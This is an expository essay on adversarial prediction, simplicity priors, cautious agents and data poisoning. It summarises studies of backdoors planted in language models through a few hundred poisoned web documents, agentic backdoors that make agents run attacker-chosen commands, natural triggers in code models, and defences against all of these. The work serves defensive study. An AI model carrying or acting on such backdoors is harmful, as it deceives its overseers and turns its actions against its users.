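No computer can run Solomonoff prediction exactly, because the method considers every possible program and no general procedure can tell which ones will keep producing output. Every real learner therefore has to leave out some hypotheses. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) gives a short proof that an adversary can exploit this.

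For any predictor that a computer can run, an adversary can construct a sequence that makes it wrong at every step. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing the earlier symbols. Yet the sequence is about as simple as the predictor, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each prediction. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe, the sequence takes 10,000 plus a small constant.

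This doesn't contradict the limit of L mistakes, which applies only if the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses. Legg's sequence can't be among them, since the learner never stops making mistakes on it. Randomizing predictions helps only in part, because the adversary can calculate the learner's probabilities and choose the less likely symbol each time. The learner then does no better than chance.

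Legg also shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence that can be described in up to n bits must itself take roughly n bits or more to describe. A simple learner therefore can't protect itself against all moderately complex adversaries, however much data or computing time it has.

The adversary must be able to run the predictor to carry out the attack. An attacker with a copy of a machine-learning model can do this. Gilboa and Samuelson, who prove a similar result, remark that it is hard to imagine the world simulating a learner's reasoning in order to refute it, which is a fair reason not to worry about data from nature.

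Sterkenburg raises a different objection, that Solomonoff's approach doesn't justify Occam's razor. The guarantees depend on the learner giving every hypothesis some weight, and they hold whichever hypotheses get the most. If a learner gave a particular 500-bit hypothesis a weight of one quarter, its regret relative to that hypothesis would be at most two bits. Sterkenburg adds that one can define the same family of universal predictors without mentioning short programs. Because any predictor favours short descriptions in some language, advice to prefer simplicity has little content until someone chooses the language.

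This objection weakens the case for a simplicity prior in particular, but it doesn't show that changing the prior would make a learner safer. A prior's weights can't add up to more than one, so at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. Raising the weight of some hypotheses means lowering the weight of others, and an adversary who can choose any rule can choose one whose weight was lowered.

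Two Solomonoff predictors based on different languages eventually agree as data accumulate. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) points out that computable approximations to them don't always agree. An arbitrary choice of language may therefore affect a computable learner's predictions indefinitely.

### Why counting mistakes is not enough

Even the ideal learner's guarantee limits only the total number of mistakes. Hutter (2007) notes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the guarantee does not cover the next prediction, however many observations came before.

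Suppose a learner has seen only 1s for about a million steps. One hypothesis is that the 1s will continue forever, and another is that they will stop at a particular step. Specifying an arbitrary step near one million takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. The second hypothesis is therefore only about 20 bits longer than the first, and an adversary who breaks the pattern at that step stays well within the limit on mistakes. Chernov and colleagues' bound on future errors after a long record includes a similar term, the number of bits needed to describe the record's length.

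Before the break happens, the learner gives it a probability of roughly 2^-20, or one in a million. Hutter shows that this probability is higher at steps that are easy to describe, such as exactly 2^20, so the learner is slightly more cautious at round numbers. An adversary therefore does better to choose a step that is hard to describe.

The harm from the break depends on what the learner has staked. The break adds one mistake to the learner's count and about 20 bits to its log loss. If an investor divides all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the learner's probabilities, at odds that double the money on the correct one, they have about a millionth of it on the break and end up with about two millionths of what they had. An investor who bets everything on the pattern continuing, as people do when they reinvest all their gains in a Ponzi scheme, is left with nothing.

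A smaller example shows how the size of the stake changes the result. Suppose an investor starts with £1 and bets a fixed share of their money at each step that a pattern will continue, winning or losing the amount staked. The pattern holds for 20 steps and then breaks.

| Share staked each time | After 20 correct predictions | After one mistake | After five mistakes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £6.73 | £6.05 | £3.97 |
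| 50% | £3,325 | £1,663 | £104 |
| 90% | £375,900 | £37,590 | £3.76 |
| 100% | £1,048,576 | £0 | £0 |

The investor who stakes 90 per cent does very well if there is only one mistake, but after five in a row has less than the investor who stakes 10 per cent. The guarantee limits the number of mistakes to L but not their timing, so it doesn't determine which share is best.

Choosing whatever has the highest expected return doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a fund pays 20 per cent a year but has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing everything, while a savings account pays 3 per cent. The fund's expected return is 0.9 × 1.2 − 1, or 8 per cent, so it looks like the better choice every year. But someone who reinvests everything in it for ten years has only a 35 per cent chance of having any money left. A better prior wouldn't help, because the investor's probabilities may already be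 accurate.

### Limiting the stakes

If the learner caps the amount it stakes, a limit on its mistakes also limits its losses. Suppose the true rule takes 500 bits, which limits the learner to 500 mistakes, and each mistake can cost at most £100. The learner can then lose at most £50,000 through its mistakes, whatever the adversary does.

Hutter proves a more general version for random sources, in which the learner chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. He assumes that no decision can lose more than one unit. If the largest possible loss is B instead, his bound becomes

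√(learner's expected loss) − √(lowest possible expected loss) ≤ √(2 × ln 2 × K × B).

The lowest possible loss is what someone who knew the source would expect to lose. Suppose that K is 500 and B, the most the learner can lose on a single decision, is £1. If the lowest possible loss over time is £1,000,000, the learner would lose at most about £1,053,000, or 5 per cent more. If the lowest possible loss is zero, the learner would lose at most £693. This limit is proportional to B, so it rises to about £69,300 if B is £100. If the learner can lose everything it has on a single decision, the bound offers no useful protection.

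A cap on the stakes of any one decision may also change what the adversary does. In Sobel's model of advisers, the enemy lies only when enough is at stake. If the decision-maker never lets one decision matter that much, the enemy has a reason to keep telling the truth.

A cap slows growth. An investor who starts with £1 and never stakes more than £1 has £21 after 20 correct predictions, while one who stakes everything each time has more than £1 million. The right cap is also hard to choose, because the learner doesn't know how long the true rule is. And some decisions can't be scaled down, such as whether to operate on a patient or open a bridge.

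### Making predictions hard to anticipate

Legg's attack makes a predictor wrong every time only if the adversary can foresee each prediction. A learner that predicts by tossing a coin the adversary can't see will be right about half the time on any sequence. Gilboa and Samuelson's learner follows its ranking of theories until its success rate falls slightly below half, then predicts at random until the rate recovers. In the long run, it is right at least half the time against any source, and it still learns to predict perfectly if the true theory is on its list.

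A learner can do better by combining many forecasters. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, builds a computable predictor that competes with every primitive-recursive forecaster. These forecasters are programs whose loops all have a length fixed before they start, so they always finish. Leshem lists them and adds them gradually, with forecaster number e joining at step e(e + 1)/2. Each starts with a small weight and loses influence as its errors accumulate. On every sequence, the combined predictor's average error rate eventually comes as close as one likes to that of any forecaster on the list, or falls below it.

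An adversary can still keep this predictor from doing better than chance, but only with a sequence on which every forecaster on the list also does no better than chance in the long run. But forecaster number 1,000 doesn't join until step 500,500, so the predictor may do badly for a long time before its guarantee becomes useful. Leshem also proves that no computable predictor can compete in this way with all computable ones.

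Randomising limits the average error over many decisions of similar size, but for a single large decision, tossing a coin leaves an even chance of ruin. An investor would do better to put half the money in each option, which has the same expected result without the risk of losing everything on one toss.

### Preparing for the worst plausible case

A more direct form of caution is to plan for the worst of several plausible hypotheses, as the agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) does. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule in the usual way. It then takes its most probable hypotheses, adding them in order until their combined probability passes a chosen threshold, and picks the plan with the best expected result under whichever of those hypotheses is worst for that plan. Raising the threshold brings in more hypotheses and makes the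 agent more pessimistic.

Suppose an investor can put £100 into a fund or into a savings account that earns £3 for certain.

| Hypothesis about the fund | Probability | Result of investing £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Very successful | 90% | gain £20 |
| Mediocre | 9% | gain £5 |
| Fraudulent | 1% | lose £100 |

The expected gain from the fund is £17.45, so an ordinary investor would choose it. A pessimist who sets the level at 95 per cent considers only the first two hypotheses and also chooses the fund, because the worse of them gives £5. At 99.5 per cent, the pessimist also considers fraud and chooses the savings account, giving up £14.45 in expected gains to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing everything.

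This rule protects the learner only from hypotheses that are probable enough to enter the set. A break at an arbitrary step near one million has a probability of about one in a million, so a pessimist who sets the level at 99.5 per cent ignores it. To include it, the level would have to be above 99.9999 per cent. But a set that large contains many other unlikely disasters, and some of them probably follow from the supposedly safe choice. For example, the bank that holds the savings might fail. If every option has an equally terrible worst case, the rule gives no reason to choose between them.

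Pessimism also discourages an agent from trying anything new, so it may never learn that a promising option is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore give their agent a mentor, a person or a trusted program that it can ask to act in its place. They prove, under certain assumptions about the agent's hypotheses, that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. For example, if no one had ever staked the whole fortune on one prediction, such an agent would probably leave that step to the mentor.

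The mentor has to be outside the adversary's control. Otherwise, the agent may learn from the mentor's example that a dangerous action is acceptable. So this kind of caution still depends partly on independent evidence, although the agent needs only a trustworthy example, not proof of what the adversary is doing.

### What caution costs

The gains that a cautious learner gives up can be large because they compound. If a fund is honest and pays 20 per cent a year, £100 grows to £3,834 in 20 years, compared with £181 in a savings account at 3 per cent. Someone who splits the £100 equally between the two ends up with £2,007 if the fund is honest and £90 if it collapses. This investor gives up nearly half of the possible gain to keep something in the worst case.

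Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often such funds are honest and how badly losing everything would hurt the investor. A pension fund with money spread over hundreds of investments can afford to lose one of them completely. A person investing their life savings in one fund can't, even if both estimate the same chance of fraud.

Refusing to act can also be dangerous. A patient who rejects an effective drug because its maker might have faked the trials may die of the disease. An adversary who knows that a learner is cautious could make a good option look risky, for instance by spreading a plausible story about faked trials. The patient then needs to compare the worst results of taking the drug and refusing it, and starting with a smaller stake doesn't help if the disease needs immediate treatment.

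## Is the planted hypothesis simpler or more complex than the truth?

Some arguments favor weakening the preference for simplicity and others favor strengthening it, because they concern different attacks. A shortcut is simpler than the true rule it replaces, but a backdoor keeps the true rule and adds a clause about the trigger, which makes it longer. The right strength for the preference depends on which kind of hypothesis the adversary plants, and it usually has to be set before the attack is known.

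### One change with opposite effects

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true rule for labelling images takes 500 bits to describe, and that a trigger clause, such as "if there is a red square in the corner, answer dog", takes another 200. A learner that uses only the true rule gives the attacker's label a probability of about one in a thousand, so each poisoned example adds about 10 bits to the code length. With k poisoned examples, the code length is 500 + 10k bits for the true rule alone and 700 bits with the clause. The two are equal when k is 20, and with more poisoned examples the rule with the clause gives the shorter code.

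The attacker needs 20 poisoned examples whether the learner has a thousand clean images or a billion. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so both rules label them the same way, and adding more of them doesn't favor either rule.

In the earlier shortcut example, the learner favored the true rule after 4,500 images. The table shows how changing the weight the learner puts on each bit of a rule's description affects both attacks.

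| Weight on simplicity | Examples needed before the true rule beats the shortcut | Poisoned examples needed before the backdoor beats the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2,250 | 10 |
| Normal | 4,500 | 20 |
| Double | 9,000 | 40 |

The learner is better off when the middle column is small and the last column is large, but changing the weight multiplies both by the same factor. Doubling it forces an attacker to supply 20 more examples to plant a backdoor, but gives one who plants a shortcut another 4,500 examples' worth of time. With these numbers, doubling the weight hurts the learner more than it helps, unless the attacker can get hardly any examples into the data.

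More clean data helps against a shortcut if some of the new examples contradict it, but it helps against a backdoor only if some of them happen to include the trigger with the correct label. Each such example adds 10 bits to the description length under the backdoored rule, so with 30 of them the attacker would need 50 poisoned examples instead of 20. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a trigger that never occurs in ordinary data.

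### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally otherwise.

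They measured success by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. A text that takes b bits per token has a perplexity of 2^b. If the phrase raises perplexity by 50, the model's writing has clearly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

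The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in other tests. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller dataset, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

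This is close to what the code-length calculation predicts. A more careful version predicts that the attacker needs slightly fewer examples as the clean data grow. If a learner must record which examples break its rule, identifying each exception takes one more bit every time the dataset doubles. With 20 times as much data, each exception would take about 14.3 bits instead of 10, and 14 poisoned examples would be enough instead of 20. Souly and colleagues tested only three different numbers of documents in their main experiment, too few to detect such a small change.

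But two of Souly and colleagues' findings don't fit the account. Networks learn from data in batches and adjust their weights after each one. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest that it has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. A code length doesn't depend on how the data is batched. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, although text without the trigger provides no evidence against the clause.

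So the result doesn't prove that the networks were minimizing code length. Perhaps clean text rarely changes the weights that govern the response to the trigger, so the effects of the poisoned documents build up even when they are far apart. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may make up for poisoned documents being a smaller share of their training data. Either effect would keep the number of poisoned documents needed nearly constant without any comparison of description lengths.

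Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, adds in its own account that the pattern might not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant faulty code or bypass a model's safeguards than to produce gibberish.

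Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed two of these questions. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command the attacker chose. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. With the other kind, the success rate never got far above 10 per cent by the end of training. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary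 tasks.

A backdoor can therefore survive clean training and control fairly complex behaviour. But the poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. The largest model was still somewhat vulnerable when the poisoned text was cut to about 500,000 tokens. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters more.

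Poison that damages a model's general quality behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and the constants C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a standard smooth model of learning, a would be 2. A small share of poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at the lowest point of its error, where the slope is zero, so the error grows with the square of the shift. Doubling the clean text while keeping the poison fixed would then cut the damage to about a quarter.

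The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues suggest is because rare examples carry much of the information in language. Clean text still dilutes the damage for any positive exponent. Halder and colleagues didn't measure backdoor success, but the contrast with Souly and colleagues' results makes sense in terms of code length. Clean text counteracts general corruption because both affect the same predictions, but a trigger clause applies only to inputs that contain the trigger.

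### Why a longer rule can be easy to learn

In the invented example, the true rule takes 500 bits and the backdoored rule 700, but the backdoor clause alone takes only 200. A learner that picks up one pattern at a time may therefore learn the clause before the true rule, as neural networks often seem to do.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, used nine attacks to poison a tenth of the training images in CIFAR-10. Under all nine, the network's training loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, or passes through the data. The network learned the poisoned images sooner when the attack was more successful.

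The researchers based a defence on this difference. Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss doesn't work, because some poisoned images still have a high loss and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 examples. If training continues for long, many clean images also have a low loss. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, Li and colleagues therefore train the network to minimise

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ,

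where ℓ is the loss on an image. While the loss is above 0.5, this is ordinary training. Below 0.5 the sign changes, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images tend to hover around the threshold, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that many drop well below it. The defender sets aside the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss. In the remaining epochs, the network learns normally from the other images and tries to increase its loss on the ones set aside, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. A small sample is enough because the poisoned images share that link.

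Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7 to 7.7 per cent and raised clean accuracy from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent.

The network may learn the poisoned images quickly partly because there are so many of them. Li and colleagues found that it learned them faster when there were more, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. But each ordinary class also has 5,000 images, so the number alone can't explain the difference. Most triggers hardly vary from one image to the next, while pictures of cars or cats vary a great deal.

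Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of simplicity more directly in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. They added a shallow branch to an image network, with only two layers between the image and the final classifier, and averaged its outputs with those of the deeper main branch. In the first few epochs, the shallow branch assigned the attacker's label to triggered images more often than the main branch did, but it classified fewer clean images correctly.

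The explanation resembles the one for linear features in Shah and colleagues' theorem. The trigger pushes the weights in a consistent direction, while the effects of clean images partly cancel out. A shallow branch can respond quickly to this push, and the one used here also has a component that focuses on the most informative part of the image. At the start of training, the signal from each kind of image was equally strong in the two branches. Within six epochs, the signal from poisoned images was over 20 times as strong in the shallow branch as in the main one under a simple patch attack, and over 1,000 times as strong under some other attacks. The signal from clean images stayed about equal in the two branches.

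This advantage is temporary, since the main branch eventually learns the backdoor too. The defence therefore adds four terms to the training objective to keep the branches apart. Two make the branches use different features and give different answers. A third discourages each branch from learning what the other learned in the previous epoch, and the fourth keeps the shallow branch learning in its initial direction. After training, the defender removes the shallow branch, which removes most of the backdoor. In tests of ten attacks on a ResNet-18, the average attack success rate fell from 94.5 to 0.4 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5 to 93.4 per cent.

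The next table compares attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after each of the two defences, with the same type of network and a tenth of the images poisoned.

| Trigger | Li and colleagues | Zhu, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed patch | 100% → 3.0% | 99.9% → 0.0% |
| Second picture blended into the image | 100% → 16.2% | 98.6% → 0.01% |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 100% → 18.5% | 85.0% → 1.1% |

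More complicated triggers were harder to remove. In the experiments with a shallow branch, two of the hardest were the pattern that differs for each image and a slight warping of the whole picture. These attacks still succeeded at least 65 per cent of the time when any of the four terms was left out. Making the branch one layer shorter or longer had much the same effect. So whether a backdoor is easy to learn depends on the trigger.

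Both defences target backdoors by treating whatever the network learns most easily as suspect. This is closer to the argument for weakening the preference for simplicity than to the argument for strengthening it. A penalty on description length counts against the extra clause, but a bias towards patterns that are quick to learn favours it. The advice to strengthen a learner's preference for simplicity is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of simplicity.

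### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

These defences assume that the attacker's pattern stands out in some way. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that any defence must make some assumption of this kind, because nothing in the data alone distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature.

Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged, so the altered pictures were still correctly labeled as cats. The hats worked as a trigger: models trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The researchers found a similar effect without changing the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet model more likely to classify the whole picture as a tennis ball.

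The hats also make it harder to say whether a planted hypothesis is simpler or more complex than the truth, because the comparison requires knowing the truth. If cats really wore hats more often than other animals, "a hat suggests a cat" would be part of the best available rule. Someone who has only the training pictures can't tell whether the pattern is real or an attacker planted it.

Khaddaj and colleagues show that earlier defences depend on assumptions too. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network, or that the trigger is small. Others assume that learning the poisoned examples doesn't help the model with clean ones. Still others assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. This last assumption is often false because models need many rare features to do well on real data.

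Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is how well a model does, on average, on examples with the feature after training on k other examples that have it. A feature is strong if one more example makes a large difference. This makes sense for an attacker who can alter only a few examples, since a weak trigger would need many more.

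To estimate these strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset and compared the results. They then removed the most suspicious images and retrained. In eight tests, this defence raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11 and 76 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

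The assumption initially failed in one of the eight tests. So many images were poisoned that half the dataset was enough to teach the backdoor fully, and one more poisoned image made no difference. Estimating the strengths from smaller samples solved this. A more basic problem is that natural features can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, which a model recognises much better with each additional picture. A defence that removes the strongest feature could remove the breed along with the backdoor, or just the breed if nobody has attacked the data.

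Similar effects occur in models that read and write program code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched models trained on clean data for natural triggers, which were variable or function names that would push a model towards a chosen wrong answer. They tried 44 combinations of model, task and target. When the task was to say whether a piece of code contained a flaw, the triggers they found succeeded on average 68 per cent of the time against one model, 38 per cent against another and 6 per cent against a third. Triggers that the researchers had planted succeeded almost every time in the same task. When models had to summarise or repair code, success rates for the natural triggers were mostly below 10 per cent.

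The natural triggers seem to come largely from accidental patterns in the training data. Each trigger the researchers checked for this contained at least one word that was unusually common in examples with the target answer. Removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing other words did, although the word had little effect on its own. Changing seven aspects of training, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, hardly mattered.

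These backdoors begin as shortcuts that nobody planted. The word predicts the answer in the training data, so a learner that looks for the shortest code has a reason to use it. An attacker who discovers the pattern can use it as a trigger. Natural backdoors may be harder to spot than planted ones. In the deeper layers of one model, inputs with a planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while inputs with a natural trigger remained mixed with ordinary ones. Of five defences that Chen and colleagues tested, only training the model to unlearn the triggers they had already found worked in most cases. It cut the success rate from 68 per cent to about 1 per cent.

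The success rates show what a determined attacker could find. They probably overstate how often ordinary code misleads the models, because some of the triggers were strings of words that few programmers would write.

### How to separate length from learning speed

Most experiments can't show whether the difficulty of an attacker's task depends more on the length of the planted rule or on how fast the network learns it, because common triggers, such as a small patch or a fixed phrase, produce rules that are both short and easy to learn. Researchers could separate the two factors by planting the same wrong answer with triggers that vary them independently.

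One trigger might be a randomly chosen pattern that makes each of 10,000 pixels slightly brighter or darker. Describing it takes about 10,000 bits, but a single artificial neuron can detect it by comparing the image with the pattern. The other trigger could count as present only if each of ten chosen groups of ten pixels contains an even number of bright pixels. Specifying the groups takes about 1,100 bits, and roughly one random image in 1,000 would pass the test by accident. This trigger is much shorter to describe, but it combines ten parity rules, which gradient descent has great difficulty learning.

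If the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on description length, the faint pattern should take about nine times as many poisoned images as the parity trigger. If it depends on learning speed, the network should learn the pattern from relatively few images and might never learn the parity trigger. The second outcome is more likely, given the proofs about parity and how easily networks learn the random patterns in availability attacks. The researchers would have to choose in advance how to describe the triggers. They couldn't estimate the description lengths from how quickly a network learns, as Marty and colleagues do, because that would be measuring learning speed twice.

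Repeating the test with different complexity penalties would show what each penalty protects against. According to the code-length calculation, doubling the weight on simplicity should double the number of poisoned images needed for either trigger. If a penalty on the size of the network's weights stopped only the parity trigger, it would give little protection in practice, because attackers have good reason to choose triggers that networks learn easily.

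## Does changing the preference stop an adversary who knows about it?

Any preference ranks hypotheses, and when two rules fit the training data equally well, the learner adopts the higher-ranked one. An adversary who knows the ranking can therefore look for a false rule near the top. Weakening or strengthening the preference for simplicity changes which rules are near the top, but there are always some rules there. Legg's theorem is the extreme case, in which the adversary runs a copy of the predictor and makes it wrong at every step.

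Most adversaries have much less freedom than that. Someone who poisons photographs usually has to keep the changes too faint for people to notice, and someone who posts documents on the web controls a tiny share of a language model's training data. Changing the preference could still be worthwhile if it forced them to use more poison or more visible patterns.

### Why more data can help and then hurt

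Marty and colleagues studied how the rule a network learns depends on the amount of data. Their networks classified handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or higher, and the shape of the digit was the reliable clue. The digits were also red or green, and the pictures came from two sources. Red went with the label "high" in one source and "low" in the other. In some experiments, pictures from only one of the sources also had a watermark, a random pattern in the last column of pixels.

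In the first set-up, three quarters of the pictures came from one source and there were no watermarks. Colour therefore gave the right label 75 per cent of the time, and shape gave it every time. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more.

In the second set-up, the two sources supplied equal numbers of pictures, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also reversed 15 per cent of the labels at random, so a network using only shape could be at most 85 per cent accurate. The colours followed the labels after this reversal, and each source had its own 50 watermarks. A network that memorised all 100 could identify a picture's source, work out which label its colour indicated, and get every label right. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and on the watermarks when they had a lot, although the watermark rule is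 useless for pictures from a new source.

Code length predicts both switches, because the longer rule saves bits on every label. Given a rule that is right 75 per cent of the time, each label takes about 0.81 bits to record, compared with about 0.61 for a rule that is right 85 per cent of the time. Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's length from how quickly a network learned it, and used the estimates to predict the dataset size at each switch. When they varied the reliability of the clues and the number of watermarks, the correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.976, where 1 would be perfect. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicted, and used both clues when the dataset was near the switching size.

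The match is close partly because the researchers used the learning speed of networks to predict what similar networks would learn. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and no single dataset produced both switches.

### How an adversary could move the range

The learner picks the robust rule at dataset sizes between the two switches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and wastes 0.15 bit per example, the true rule takes 500 bits and wastes 0.05, and a complex but unreliable cue takes 5,000 bits and wastes nothing. The learner switches from the shortcut to the true rule after 450 / 0.10 = 4,500 examples, and from the true rule to the cue after 4,500 / 0.05 = 90,000.

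Marty and colleagues' experiments had no adversary, but the same arithmetic shows what one could do.

| Change | Dataset sizes at which the true rule wins |
|---|---|
| None | 4,500 to 90,000 |
| Adversary removes exceptions, so the shortcut wastes 0.06 bit | 45,000 to 90,000 |
| Adversary simplifies the cue to 1,000 bits | 4,500 to 10,000 |
| Adversary does both | none |
| Learner doubles the weight on simplicity | 9,000 to 180,000 |

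An adversary could simplify the cue, for example by using fewer watermarks. With both changes, the learner switches directly from the shortcut to the cue and never adopts the true rule.

Doubling the weight on simplicity moves the range, but the upper end is still 20 times the lower one. An adversary who knows the weight and the size of the dataset only has to move the range so that it excludes that size. With 20,000 examples and the normal weight, the adversary succeeds by reducing the shortcut's waste below 0.0725 bit or the cue's length below 1,500 bits. Doubling the weight raises the waste threshold to 0.095 bit and lowers the length threshold to 1,000 bits. This makes the shortcut attack easier and the cue attack harder, and an adversary who knows about the change will choose the easier attack.

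### Defences against availability attacks

Researchers have tested several defences against availability attacks, which usually plant an easily learned pattern in every training image. Adversarial training has the strongest theoretical support. At each step, the learner looks for the small change to a training image that would increase its error most, and trains on the changed image. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that

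error on the original images ≤ worst-case error on the poisoned images,

provided that the attacker moved each image by no more than the distance the learner prepares for. The original image is then one of the possibilities the learner has to consider, so a rule that does well on all of them must do well on the original.

They tested this with six attacks on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 scored between 9.4 and 61.4 per cent on clean images after ordinary training, depending on the attack, and between 82.8 and 86.7 per cent after adversarial training. But when nobody had poisoned the data, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 94.6 to 85.2 per cent.

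The theorem's guarantee holds only if the distance the learner prepares for is at least as large as the attacker's changes. If that distance is much larger, the limit on the learner's error becomes too loose to be of much use. In another set of experiments, the best distance ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4, even though the attacks all had the same limit of 0.5.

Tao and colleagues also returned to the pictures that join a digit to a photograph, on which Shah and colleagues had found that adversarial training didn't help. Shah and colleagues had let every pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Tao and colleagues let the digit change completely and kept the photograph fixed. Three networks trained this way got between 88.6 and 91.2 per cent of pictures right when the digits were random, compared with about 49 per cent after ordinary training. But this improvement came from specifying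 in training which half of the picture the networks shouldn't rely on, and an adversary who knew that could plant a pattern in the photograph.

Much simpler methods also work. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested 12 attacks against ordinary image compression, such as converting pictures to JPEG or greyscale. JPEG discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and greyscale removes colour differences, so each can destroy a faint pattern while leaving objects recognisable. Compression restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73 per cent on average.

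The simplicity of a planted pattern can also reveal it. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes training a linear classifier on a suspect dataset. If the classifier fits the images closely, the defender has reason to suspect poisoning, because linear classifiers do badly on clean photographs.

### Why no single defence stops every attack

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, used this weakness to build another defence. They fitted a linear model to the poisoned images, removed the directions in the data that the model relied on, and trained a network on what was left. This method, called orthogonal projection, in effect stops the network from using whatever is most useful to a linear learner. They compared it with adversarial training on 11 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy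 on clean images after training on four of these versions and on unpoisoned data.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Noise that flat boundaries can separate | 25.8% | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| Autoregressive pattern | 13.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| One pixel changed | 15.4% | 11.8% | 87.9% |
| One pixel changed, plus a pattern | 20.1% | 12.2% | 39.4% |

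Both defences work against Yu and colleagues' linearly separable noise. Orthogonal projection fails against the autoregressive pattern because that pattern has no linear shortcut. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore conclude that an availability attack doesn't need linearly separable noise. But a small two-layer image network can separate the autoregressive patterns, so they suggest that simplicity in a broader sense may be what matters.

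The one-pixel attack makes a large change to the same pixel in every image of a class. Adversarial training prepares a model for small changes to every pixel, so it gives no protection against this attack, but a linear model finds the pixel easily. Combining the changed pixel with a second pattern defeats adversarial training and greatly weakens projection. Each defence rules out one kind of easy pattern, and the attacker can use another.

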